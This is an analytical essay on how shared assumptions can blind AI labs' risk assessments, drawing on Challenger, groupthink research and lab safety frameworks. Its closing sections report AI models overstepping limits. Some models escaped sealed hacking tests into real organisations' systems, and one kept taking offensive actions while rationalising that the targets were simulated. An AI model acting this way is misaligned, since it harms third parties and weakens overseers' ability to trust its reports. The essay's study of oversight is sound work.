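# Blind Spots in AI Labs' Risk Assessment and the Role of Outside Challengers

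## Who judges risk inside an AI lab, and who counts as an outsider?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before releasing a new model, each company tries to assess whether the model could contribute to a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into critical computer systems, or acting against the people who run it. The company's own staff do most of this assessment, and its executives decide how to respond to the findings.

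They do so under rules that the companies wrote for themselves. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve developers with a document of this kind. Such frameworks have since served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, though it is still unclear what would count as a violation. The company still largely decides whether a particular model has crossed a line set in its framework.

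Critics and defenders of this arrangement argue over two claims. The first is that the people who judge risk share a mission, similar training and often friends, so they can all miss the same thing. The second is that outsiders would catch what they miss. Both claims are plausible but not obviously true.

### From a test to a decision

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the highest level of hacking ability on its scale. Two weeks later, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company had concluded that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, which it calls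 Critical.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company decides whether a model's capabilities have crossed a threshold. Staff first decide which scores would signal a possible problem, then run automated tests. They test a version of the model that hardly ever refuses a request, since an attacker might find a way round refusals. They treat the result as a minimum estimate of the model's capabilities, because better tools may later draw more out of it. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which may involve experts attacking the model, laboratory studies or tests by an outside organisation.

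For a model over the threshold, staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the harm could occur, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works, and the remaining risk. The advisory group then recommends deployment, more testing or stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. OpenAI has said that this committee and the full board reviewed the safety assessment of its 2024 model o1.

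Test scores inform what OpenAI calls a "holistic judgment", but no score settles the matter by itself at any step. The standard can also change. The 2025 text required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level, and OpenAI wrote that it expected to revise the framework before any model got there. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported the rewrite in August, after Astra had neared the threshold. OpenAI was therefore revising its rules at roughly the same time as it was deciding where Astra stood under them. It may also have been reorganizing the staff who run the tests. Goryachev (2026), in *OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team*, a blog post relaying a Financial Times story from the same week, wrote that OpenAI had folded its Preparedness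 team into other groups.

Anthropic puts most of the same material into a risk report, a single document that argues how likely its models are to cause catastrophic harm. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, the company publishes a report every three to six months, covering all the models it has released and the riskier ones it uses only internally. Staff experts draft the report. Colleagues then look for weak methods and missing evidence, and some trusted outsiders usually comment as well. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will do with the models. They send the decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only after deciding. The Trust's members have no financial stake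 in Anthropic and elect part of its board.

That order has one exception. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models impose similar risks anyway (the policy's term is "marginal risk"), both the board and the trust have to approve the report.

A safety case is narrower than a risk report. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Stelling and colleagues list three usual arguments: the model lacks the ability to do the harm, safeguards would stop it even if it had the ability, or it is unlikely to try. Unlike a safety case, which always argues for safety, a risk report can conclude that the danger is high, and Anthropic has committed to saying so when it thinks that is true. In practice the two overlap a good deal, because a risk report that finds the danger low has to contain something like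 a safety case.

The easiest of the three arguments, that the model isn't capable enough to be dangerous, is becoming harder to make. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Who interprets the results matters much more when they are mixed than when a model fails every test of dangerous capabilities.

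At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group judges risk inside the company, and above it is the Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes as part of the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. At Anthropic, the job falls to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic reports that directors appointed by the trust now form a majority of the board. Google DeepMind, a subsidiary of Alphabet, relies on internal councils, including the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council named in its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework. Many other developers have documented less. Seven of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded scored zero for involving internal auditors, although a document's grade is only a rough guide to what a company does.

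### What a blind spot is

A blind spot is a risk, or a flaw in reasoning about risk, that an organisation misses because its members share the assumption that hides it.

Suppose that a lab's biologists write a test of whether a model helps people make a dangerous pathogen. They have all spent years at the bench, and without realizing it they write only the questions a trained user would ask. The model adds little to what trained users already know, so it scores low and the lab reports that the danger is small. A beginner needs different help and might have gained a great deal from the model. A trial with beginners would have shown this, but nobody thought to run one. This example is invented, but the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, lists tests that assume a certain level of user skill among the problems that outside reviewers look for.

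The same failure would be classified differently if one detail changed. If the danger came from a technique that nobody had discovered when the lab ran its test, the risk was unknowable, and no reviewer would have found it. If the lab did test beginners, saw that they gained, and released the model because it thought the benefits were larger, it knowingly accepted the risk. That may have been reckless, but it was not an oversight. If the lab saw the result and left it out of the report, it concealed the risk.

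These cases need different remedies. A blind spot may only need someone who doesn't share the assumption to look at the evidence and question it. When executives have already seen and accepted a risk, another reviewer does little, and someone has to be able to refuse or make the disagreement public. When a company conceals a risk, outsiders need access to evidence that the company hasn't selected for them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) sort audits into four levels of assurance. An auditor can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and they judge the top two levels not yet feasible. When a risk is unknowable, a lab can only leave a margin for error and keep watching after release.

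After an accident, it can be hard to tell which kind of failure occurred, because hindsight tends to make unknowable risks look like blind spots. A fairer test is whether a competent person who didn't share the insiders' assumption, and who had only the evidence available at the time, would have raised the problem. Written records also help identify the failure. OpenAI documents why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might stop holding. If what went wrong is on that list, the company accepted the risk. If it is missing and an outsider could have supplied it, it is reasonable to suspect a blind spot or concealment.

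An assumption can also lead a lab to overlook a whole category of danger. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve developers scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, because their frameworks focus on categories fixed in advance, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. These scores measure commitments, so they don't show that any of the developers has missed a risk.

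### Four kinds of outsider

An outside challenger is anyone not employed by the lab whose task is to question its judgements of risk. These people have very different jobs.

An outside director sits on the company's board but is not part of its management. Anthropic's trustees are one step further removed from management. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October ahead of selling shares to the public, the trust generally elects and removes the directors who make up a majority of the board. Anthropic says existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company.

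An advisory council is a group of outsiders whose advice the company may ignore. Individual experts can have the same role. For example, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may ask an independent specialist for an opinion on the evidence it is reviewing, which it then considers alongside other inputs.

An external reviewer is an outside organisation that examines a lab's risk report or safety case. The Frontier Model Forum describes the work as tracing each step from evidence to conclusion and looking for unstated assumptions, circular arguments, and places where the lab has treated a lack of evidence for danger as evidence of safety. At Anthropic, the reviewer receives the report, with almost nothing removed, within a week of the board and trust receiving it, and the company asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days. By then the chief executive has normally made the decision. Anthropic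 says it will try to move the review ahead of the board's, and may require this later. For now, a full review is compulsory only if the report covers a model past the threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the conclusion. The trust can ask for a review in other cases.

An embedded evaluator works inside the lab with some of an employee's access. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the share filing, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) expects Anthropic to take in such evaluators even without an industry-wide agreement.

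| | What can they see? | How much time do they have? | Can they block a decision? | Can they publish? | Who can remove them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Outside director or trustee** | Board papers and briefings; at Anthropic also the risk report and the staff's criticism of it | Part-time, usually over years | Sometimes; at Anthropic a report that leans on marginal risk needs their approval | Rarely, since they owe the company confidentiality | For directors, whoever elects them; at Anthropic, the trust for most seats |
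| **Advisory council member** | What the company chooses to show | Occasional meetings | No | Depends on the agreement with the company | Usually the company |
| **External reviewer** | One report, at Anthropic almost unredacted, and answers to follow-up questions | Weeks; 30 days at Anthropic | No | At Anthropic yes, except for confidential information; elsewhere it depends on the contract | The company can pick someone else next time; at Anthropic the trust must approve the choice |
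| **Embedded evaluator** | Some internal systems, documents and staff | As long as the placement lasts | Not normally | Depends on the contract | Usually the company, by ending the placement |

The entries for council members and embedded evaluators are the least firm, because terms vary by arrangement. Brundage and colleagues note that the public rarely sees the contracts under which labs share private information, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments. The wording on publication matters a lot, because a redaction right lets a company remove information from an outsider's report before it appears, while a publication veto lets it block the whole report.

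The power to stop a decision and the knowledge needed to question it mostly belong to different people. Directors and trustees may be able to block a decision, but they depend heavily on what they are told by the staff whose judgement they have to question. An evaluator inside the lab may see the raw results but have no vote.

Being off a lab's payroll is also a fairly weak test of independence. Anthropic has a stricter one for external reviewers. The reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in the company, and the individuals must have no close personal relationship with anyone who works there, defined as family ties, romantic relationships and shared living arrangements. The need to mention shared living arrangements suggests how small the field is. The rule still allows friends, former colleagues and people who entered the field by the same route as the lab's staff and may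 have learned the subject from the same people. It would be hard to exclude them all, because Anthropic also wants reviewers with significant experience of testing models for dangerous abilities, and the Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can do such work to a high standard.

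## How can a shared mission lead experts to the same mistake?

Friendship and common training can lead people to misjudge risk in the same direction, though they don't cause the misjudgment itself. Researchers who study groups and accidents have described several ways this happens, with much better evidence for some than for others.

### Who joins, who leaves and what newcomers learn

Some of the agreement inside an organisation exists before anyone there has judged a risk. The psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued in *The People Make the Place* (1987) that organisations grow more uniform over time because people apply to places whose goals they like, managers hire those who seem to fit, and those who fit badly leave. Schneider and colleagues later examined personality data on about 13,000 managers in 142 American organisations and found that managers in the same organisation tended to have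 similar personalities. This is only indirect evidence that they would agree about risk, since personality is different from belief about risk.

An organisation founded on a mission probably selects more strongly for shared beliefs than an ordinary employer does. In a lab of 100 researchers, 20 might think its next model is too dangerous to release. If 15 of them resign, the share of doubters falls from 20% to about 6%, although nobody has changed their mind and no new evidence has come in.

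The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Late in 1944 he learned that the Germans had given up their bomb project, and he left. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds. In a 1985 essay, Rotblat recalled that scientific curiosity was the most common reason his colleagues gave for staying.

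In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) make a related complaint, quoting a critique that the AI safety field has settled on a narrow set of technical solutions and ignores work from outside its own discipline and ideology. Kroll and colleagues also start from a strong assumption, because they refuse to consider risks from hypothetical future AI.

Newcomers then learn how the people around them think. James March modelled this in a 1991 simulation of an imaginary organisation. Members learned from the organisation's shared beliefs, and the organisation updated those beliefs to match the members who had been right more often. When members adopted the shared beliefs quickly, everyone soon agreed and learning stopped, because nobody held a different view that could correct the rest. The shared beliefs ended up more accurate when members learned more slowly.

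Much of this learning can happen before a person is hired. A NASA manager told the sociologist Diane Vaughan that he and his colleagues were all engineers by training, "so by training we think alike". In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) argues that engineers learn early to expect tight budgets, deadlines and compromise wherever they end up working. If so, an engineer from another company might have shared NASA's assumptions.

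### Groupthink

The best-known theory of how agreement leads groups to bad decisions comes from the psychologist Irving Janis. In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), he studied American foreign policy disasters, including the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, to understand why capable advisers had approved such poor plans. He concluded that members of a close group can come to value agreement so much that they stop examining their plans critically.

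The central condition is cohesion, which means that members like one another and want to remain in the group. Janis didn't think cohesion was enough by itself. The danger grows when the group has little contact with outside opinion, its leader reveals a preference early, it has no regular method for comparing options, or its members share a background and an ideology. Stress increases the danger, particularly after a recent failure or when nobody can see a better plan than the leader's.

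Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members feel invulnerable and take the group's morality for granted. They explain away warnings and hold crude stereotypes of their opponents. They keep doubts to themselves, mistake silence for agreement, and pressure anyone who disagrees to conform. A few become "mindguards", who shield the group from unwelcome information.

Researchers have had trouble confirming Janis's theory as a whole. In a laboratory experiment, Matie Flowers (1977) had some group leaders push their own view and others invite discussion. Groups with open leaders proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts, as the theory predicts, but cohesion made no detectable difference. Philip Tetlock (1979) compared leaders' public statements from the decisions Janis classed as failures with statements from those he classed as successes. In the failures, leaders described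 the issues more simply and praised their own side more. The theory also predicts that they would be harsher about their opponents, but they weren't noticeably so.

In *Beyond Fiasco* (1993), Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller pointed out that most of the support for groupthink came from case studies of decisions already known to have failed. Someone who knows a plan failed can usually find a moment when a doubter kept quiet, but may never check how often doubters kept quiet about plans that worked.

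Brian Mullen and colleagues pooled the experiments in 1994 and found that groups held together by personal liking tended to make worse decisions, while groups held together by commitment to the task tended to make better ones. The experimental groups were small and short-lived, so it's a stretch to apply this to a company. If the finding does carry over, friendships among the people who judge risk would be more worrying than their belief in the mission.

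The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 fits the theory of groupthink badly in one important respect, because the engineers who had doubts voiced them. Social scientists nonetheless treated it as a case of groupthink for a time. According to Astronomy magazine, they noted that NASA had never lost a crew in flight and had grown overconfident, and that the engineers who gave the warning worked for an outside firm.

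### How damage became acceptable

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Each of its two solid-fuel boosters was made of segments, with a pair of rubber O-rings sealing each joint. One of these seals failed, and hot gas burned through the wall of the booster. NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had known for years that hot gas was damaging the rings.

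The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the problem back to the 1970s. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the rings. In a 1977 test, the joint opened under pressure when it should have closed. An engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center recommended a redesign, but Thiokol didn't think the result showed a serious problem. The second shuttle flight, in November 1981, came back with 0.053 inches burned off one ring. A year later, Marshall accepted that the second ring in each joint might not work as a backup. Headquarters waived the backup requirement, and flights continued.

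After more damage in February 1984, engineers calculated that hot gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a laboratory test had shown that a ring still sealed with 0.095 inches missing. With a margin of about 5%, NASA accepted that some erosion might happen on future flights. It now treated damage as acceptable within a limit, rather than as a sign that the joint didn't work as designed.

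Flights soon went outside that range. In January 1985, on the coldest launch so far, gas got past the first ring in two joints and blackened the grease behind it. Thiokol concluded that this is "not desirable but is acceptable". That April, a ring in a different kind of joint lost 0.171 inches, almost twice the supposed maximum, because it had never sealed. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, responded with a "launch constraint", which required reviewers to address the problem before each flight, but he then waived it six times in a row.

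Even the safety check contributed to the damage. To test the seals before a flight, technicians pumped air into each joint, and over time they raised the pressure to make the test more reliable. The air blew holes in the protective putty, which let jets of hot gas reach the rings. In the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88% as the test pressure increased. Witnesses from both organisations told the commission that they had known about the effect. They kept the higher pressure because they wanted to be sure that the seals passed.

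Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept warning signs as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong. After each flight, engineers found damage, treated it as a possible danger, analysed it, judged it an acceptable risk, and flew again. They used each safe return as evidence for the next decision. In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why the warnings looked weaker at the time than they do now. A flight with damage might be followed by one without, which suggested that a fix had worked. An unusual incident seemed unlikely to recur. Once damage became common, it looked normal for the machine.

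When Vaughan checked the managers' supposed violations against NASA's procedures, she found that the managers had followed the rules. A waiver, for example, was a formal document that recorded an extra review. She had expected to find misconduct, and the commission had portrayed the managers as breaking rules to keep to a schedule. The engineers who opposed the final launch had themselves judged the damage acceptable in earlier analyses.

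The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, was less forgiving. NASA officials had claimed a safety factor of three because erosion reached only a third of the depth at which a ring failed. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman compared the eroded ring to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. Such a bridge has no safety factor, because the beam wasn't supposed to crack. He also likened relying on past flights to playing Russian roulette, where surviving one shot is little evidence that the next will be safe.

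Vaughan rejects the roulette comparison because the engineers had done a good deal of analysis and believed it. That is a fair defence of their honesty, but it doesn't justify their inference, since they still didn't understand why the damage varied so much from flight to flight.

### The night before the launch

On January 27, 1986, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that temperatures at the launch site would fall far below freezing. That evening they held a conference call with NASA managers in Alabama and Florida. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who had worked on the seals for years, explained that cold rubber stiffens and takes longer to fill a gap. He later compared it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the seals on the coldest previous flight. The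 forecast for launch time was about 26°F.

Testimony to the Presidential Commission shows how that recommendation was abandoned. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by it, but added that he wouldn't launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. Someone pointed out that gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. When NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't.

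Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against launching, and stopped when they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager there, said they had to make a management decision, and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without polling the engineers. When Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launching, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

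Lund later testified that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that the boosters were ready to fly. That night its staff tried instead to show that the boosters would fail, and, he said, "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work". It took him several days to notice the switch. There was so little data on cold launches that neither side could have proved its case, so the outcome depended heavily on which side was required to prove it.

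Better evidence was already available. The managers compared the temperatures of the damaged flights, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern, but left out the undamaged flights. When the commission included them, it found damage on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer, and on all four flights at 63°F or colder. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300. The commission chose its dividing line after the accident, which makes the pattern look somewhat stronger than it is. Still, this is about as clear a blind spot as the case offers, because a competent outsider could have asked to see the other flights.

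It is less clear how the engineers as a whole saw the decision. Boisjoly testified that no engineer in the room had argued for launching. According to Vaughan, 15 working engineers took part in the conference, and the commission took testimony only from the seven who had opposed the launch. Boisjoly disliked her account as well, telling her, "You make us sound like puppets." His complaint has some force, since explaining the decision as a product of culture plays down the people who fought it.

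### Information that stays within one team

The officials with the final say over the launch never heard about the argument. Mulloy spoke to one of them, Arnold Aldrich, at about 11:30 that night. They discussed whether ships could recover the boosters in bad weather, but Mulloy didn't mention the seals, because he thought his own level of management had resolved the issue.

Vaughan thinks an organisation's structure can obscure a problem from the people responsible for overseeing it, even when nobody is trying to hide anything. She calls this "structural secrecy". At NASA's lowest level of review, engineers argued for whole days over thick packets of charts. By the time an issue reached the top, it took up two pages and ten minutes, and most of the ambiguity had gone. A risk report for an AI company's board has to compress its evidence in much the same way.

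Small groups overlook information their members have, even without a hierarchy. In 1985, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus gave each member of a group some facts that everyone had and some that nobody else had. The best choice was clear only if members combined their private facts, but they mostly discussed what they all already knew. Li Lu and colleagues reviewed 65 such studies in 2012 and found that groups whose facts were split among members were about eight times less likely to reach the right answer than groups whose members each had all the facts.

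Feynman found a similar division in NASA's estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight. They ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with working engineers giving the higher estimates of risk and managers the lower ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, or about 1 in 68.

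Job titles don't explain all of the disagreement. NASA's managers put the chance of a main engine failure at 1 in 100,000, while engineers at Marshall put it at 1 in 300. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines, said 1 in 10,000, about 30 times more optimistic than the Marshall engineers. An independent engineer who consulted for NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. Four estimates can't establish a pattern, but they show that people with a shared mission still disagreed about the danger. Some people inside NASA had roughly the right number, but their managers either hadn't heard it or hadn't believed it.

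### Money and deadlines

Feynman suggested that the managers might have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to keep government money coming, or might have believed their own figure. Experiments suggest that these two explanations are hard to separate. In a 1995 study, Linda Babcock and colleagues gave pairs of people the same file on a lawsuit, assigned one to each side, and paid them to predict what a judge would award. Those playing the plaintiff predicted much larger awards than those playing the defendant. The gap shrank when people learned which side they were on only after reading the file, so having a stake seems to have changed how they read the evidence.

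At NASA, money also affected which problems got attention. A booster manager told Vaughan that in the years before the accident he had spent far more time on parachutes than on the seals. If a parachute failed, NASA lost an expensive booster when it sank, whereas eroded seals "didn't have serious economic consequences".

Deadlines had a more gradual effect. Feynman described how officials relaxed the standards for certifying the shuttle's parts so that flights could leave on time, often using arguments that sounded logical. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues by analogy that AI companies face the same pressure. Its case studies can show how standards drift, but not how often that drift ends in disaster.

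### "If we do not build it, someone less careful will"

Everyone at NASA understood that delaying a launch was the cautious choice, but people at a company whose mission is to make a dangerous technology safe can disagree about which choice is cautious.

Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models describes the company's position as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. Sam Altman used similar reasoning before OpenAI was founded. In a May 2015 email to Elon Musk, later made public through a lawsuit, he wrote that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first.

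The argument works only if someone else is likely to build a comparable system about as soon and with less care. The careful developer's involvement must also make the overall outcome safer, and being safer than a rival isn't enough to ensure that. Suppose, using invented numbers and treating the two risks as independent, that a rival's project carries a 10% chance of catastrophe and the careful lab's carries 2%. If the careful lab replaces the rival, the risk falls to 2%. If the rival carries on, both projects are dangerous and the total risk rises to almost 12%. To break even, the careful lab would then have to bring the rival's risk down to about 8.2%, perhaps by sharing safety research or helping to shape regulation. This calculation leaves out the possibility that a new competitor makes everyone hurry.

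The argument may still be right. Some safety research probably does require access to the most capable models, and a leading company has more influence over rules and industry habits than a bystander. But accepting the argument makes several conclusions easier to reach.

One shared belief is that slowing down is dangerous because any lost ground goes to somebody worse. Whoever wants a delay then has to prove that it wouldn't help a rival, which is close to the position Thiokol's engineers were in. Commercial success also starts to count as a safety measure, since revenue pays for the computing power that keeps the company at the frontier. Staff then have less reason to be suspicious when a safety judgement suits the business. A risk that would look unacceptable on its own can also look tolerable next to what competitors are doing. Anthropic's rule requiring approval for arguments from marginal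 risk partly guards against this.

The argument also depends on a company's judgement that it is more careful than its rivals. If three companies each believe they are the most careful, at least two of them are wrong. Companies are badly placed to make this judgement because their staff see their own precautions in detail and their rivals' mostly from the outside.

Rotblat's experience suggests that people can also keep pursuing a shared mission after its justification has gone. The fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1942, but by the end of 1944 it no longer justified the project, and almost everyone carried on anyway. A company could guard against this by writing down in advance what would invalidate its argument for continuing, such as a rival matching its safeguards or agreeing to a verified pause.

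### When a shared mission helps people speak up

In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and other Berkeley researchers began studying aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power, where people did dangerous work with surprisingly few accidents. They called these high-reliability organisations. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe summarised the findings in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001). Staff in these organisations treat small failures as possible signs of large ones, distrust simple explanations, and let whoever knows most about a problem make the decision, whatever their rank.

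In one of their examples, a sailor on the carrier Carl Vinson reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Commanders diverted every airborne plane to bases on land until the crew found the tool. The next day they commended the sailor at a formal ceremony. Because the crew shared a commitment to safety, they saw admitting a mistake as an act of loyalty.

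Amy Edmondson found in a 1996 study of eight hospital units that those with better leadership and teamwork recorded more medication errors, apparently because nurses there felt able to report them. An organisation's own records are therefore hard to interpret, because a short list of problems may mean either that there are few or that people aren't reporting them.

NASA had a group like this too. Feynman thought the shuttle's flight software was checked to the highest standard. After the programmers tested their own work, a separate team took what he called an "adversary attitude" and looked for faults as a suspicious customer might. Everyone treated an error found at that stage as very serious, and there had been only about six. The software staff worked for the same shuttle program and under the same budget pressure as the people responsible for the boosters. Their managers had nevertheless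 begun to suggest cutting the tests.

According to Vaughan, the same booster engineers who opposed Challenger's launch had earlier forced a two-month delay, and NASA had already postponed Challenger's final flight three times. Staff who believed in the program were willing to stop it for a danger they recognised, but they had more trouble with one they had learned to regard as ordinary.

AI companies may not be able to simply copy the high-reliability organisations. The researchers picked them for their good records, and studying only successes risks the same mistake as studying only failures. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan examined the American nuclear arsenal, which looked like a good candidate for the theory, and found a long list of near-accidents. He also found that loyalty and fear of blame had sometimes led people to cover up problems instead of learning from them.

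Feedback is probably the bigger difference. Vaughan (2024) considers air traffic control a mostly successful case, but controllers handle aircraft all day and soon find out when they have made a mistake. A company that underestimates the chance of a catastrophe may see nothing unusual until one happens.

An organization may repeat a mistake even after a disaster. In 2003, NASA lost the shuttle Columbia and its crew of seven after a piece of insulating foam struck the wing during launch. Foam had been hitting shuttles for years, and engineers had come to accept it much as they had accepted the damaged rings. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's safety staff had stayed silent about foam strikes when they should have acted as a check. NASA also had an independent outside safety panel, but Vaughan found that it visited too rarely to follow events for itself and heard about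 a problem only if NASA's engineers had already decided it was serious.

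## What signs are there of shared blind spots at AI labs?

After the Challenger accident, investigators could read years of test records and question the people involved under oath. Nobody has had that kind of access to an AI lab, so the evidence of shared blind spots there is patchier. It includes one well-documented set of incidents, ratings of written policies, comparisons with past disasters, and accounts from current and former staff.

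### The test environments that nobody checked

AI companies often measure their models' hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find secret information on a practice network. They switch off some safeguards for these tests, so the network normally has to be sealed off from the internet. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own tests.

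Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, covers 141,006 test runs. Staff found three incidents in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. All three involved test environments from Irregular, a security firm that works with several leading labs. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. According to Anthropic, neither it nor Irregular knew. The two affected organisations Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything either.

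This looks like a blind spot. A competent outsider could have asked how anyone knew the environment was sealed, and checking the connection would have answered the question. Anthropic also identified the belief that had made the question seem unnecessary. Practice ranges full of fictional targets can look low-risk because, as the company put it, "nothing inside them is real".

General neglect of security doesn't explain the mistake well. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a large security drive that began in early April. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, paused most new product features, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Anthropic says the people doing this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties, where the company relied largely on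 one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment itself. Commercial pressure is also a weak explanation, because checking a connection costs very little compared with what Anthropic was already spending.

Staff generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards, so they were unlikely to catch the problem. The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. Someone who read a random 1% of the transcripts would have had roughly a 6% chance of seeing any of the six.

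Anthropic's first search for incidents involving a mistaken belief about internet access depended partly on another mistaken belief about access. It covered only transcripts in which staff believed that a model could have reached the internet, and it relied on an AI agent to look through them. In August, staff were assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and was preparing to investigate, when they found a set that the search had missed. That set contained a fourth incident, from January.

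Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

A competitor's disclosure had started the search. Anthropic's staff found the fourth incident while preparing for an outside investigation by METR, because they had to hand over their records. It had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

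It is less clear that a shared mission contributed to the mistake. Irregular, an outside evaluator, made the same assumption as its client. Irregular explained in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that one of the faulty evaluations affected several of its customers. Companies with different cultures had therefore used the same test without noticing the problem, which suggests that the mistake came from a common supplier more than from common beliefs.

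Poor communication is another possible explanation. Irregular's engineers may have known about the open connection and thought that Anthropic knew too. Irregular sometimes gives models controlled internet access on purpose, because real attackers use the internet. It now plans to document the setup and assumptions of each test with its customers "to prevent future misunderstandings", and Anthropic also described the mistake as a misunderstanding between the two companies. But both companies call the access unintentional, so a shared assumption still seems more likely. Deadlines may have made the open connection harder to notice, since Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete its evaluations.

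### An explanation that Anthropic withdrew

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure (a failure to make the model behave as its developers intend). The models' written reasoning had repeatedly described real systems as simulated, and the company took this as evidence of what the models believed.

By September, Anthropic no longer accepted that explanation. Researchers had edited the transcript of the most worrying run, by a model called Claude Mythos 5, to make it clearer that the model was on the real internet. The model still took offensive actions, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing with the task. It also wrote that it shouldn't have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

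Anthropic attributes the July mistake to its hurry to disclose the incidents. A shared habit of trusting what models write could have caused it, but the company's researchers already knew from their own evaluations that a model's written reasoning can leave things out.

Anthropic's original explanation of the incidents was also convenient for the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that the company wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and later had to walk the letter back. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled this better. The statement is weak evidence of a blind spot, because haste, self-interest or an honest misreading could also have led to it.

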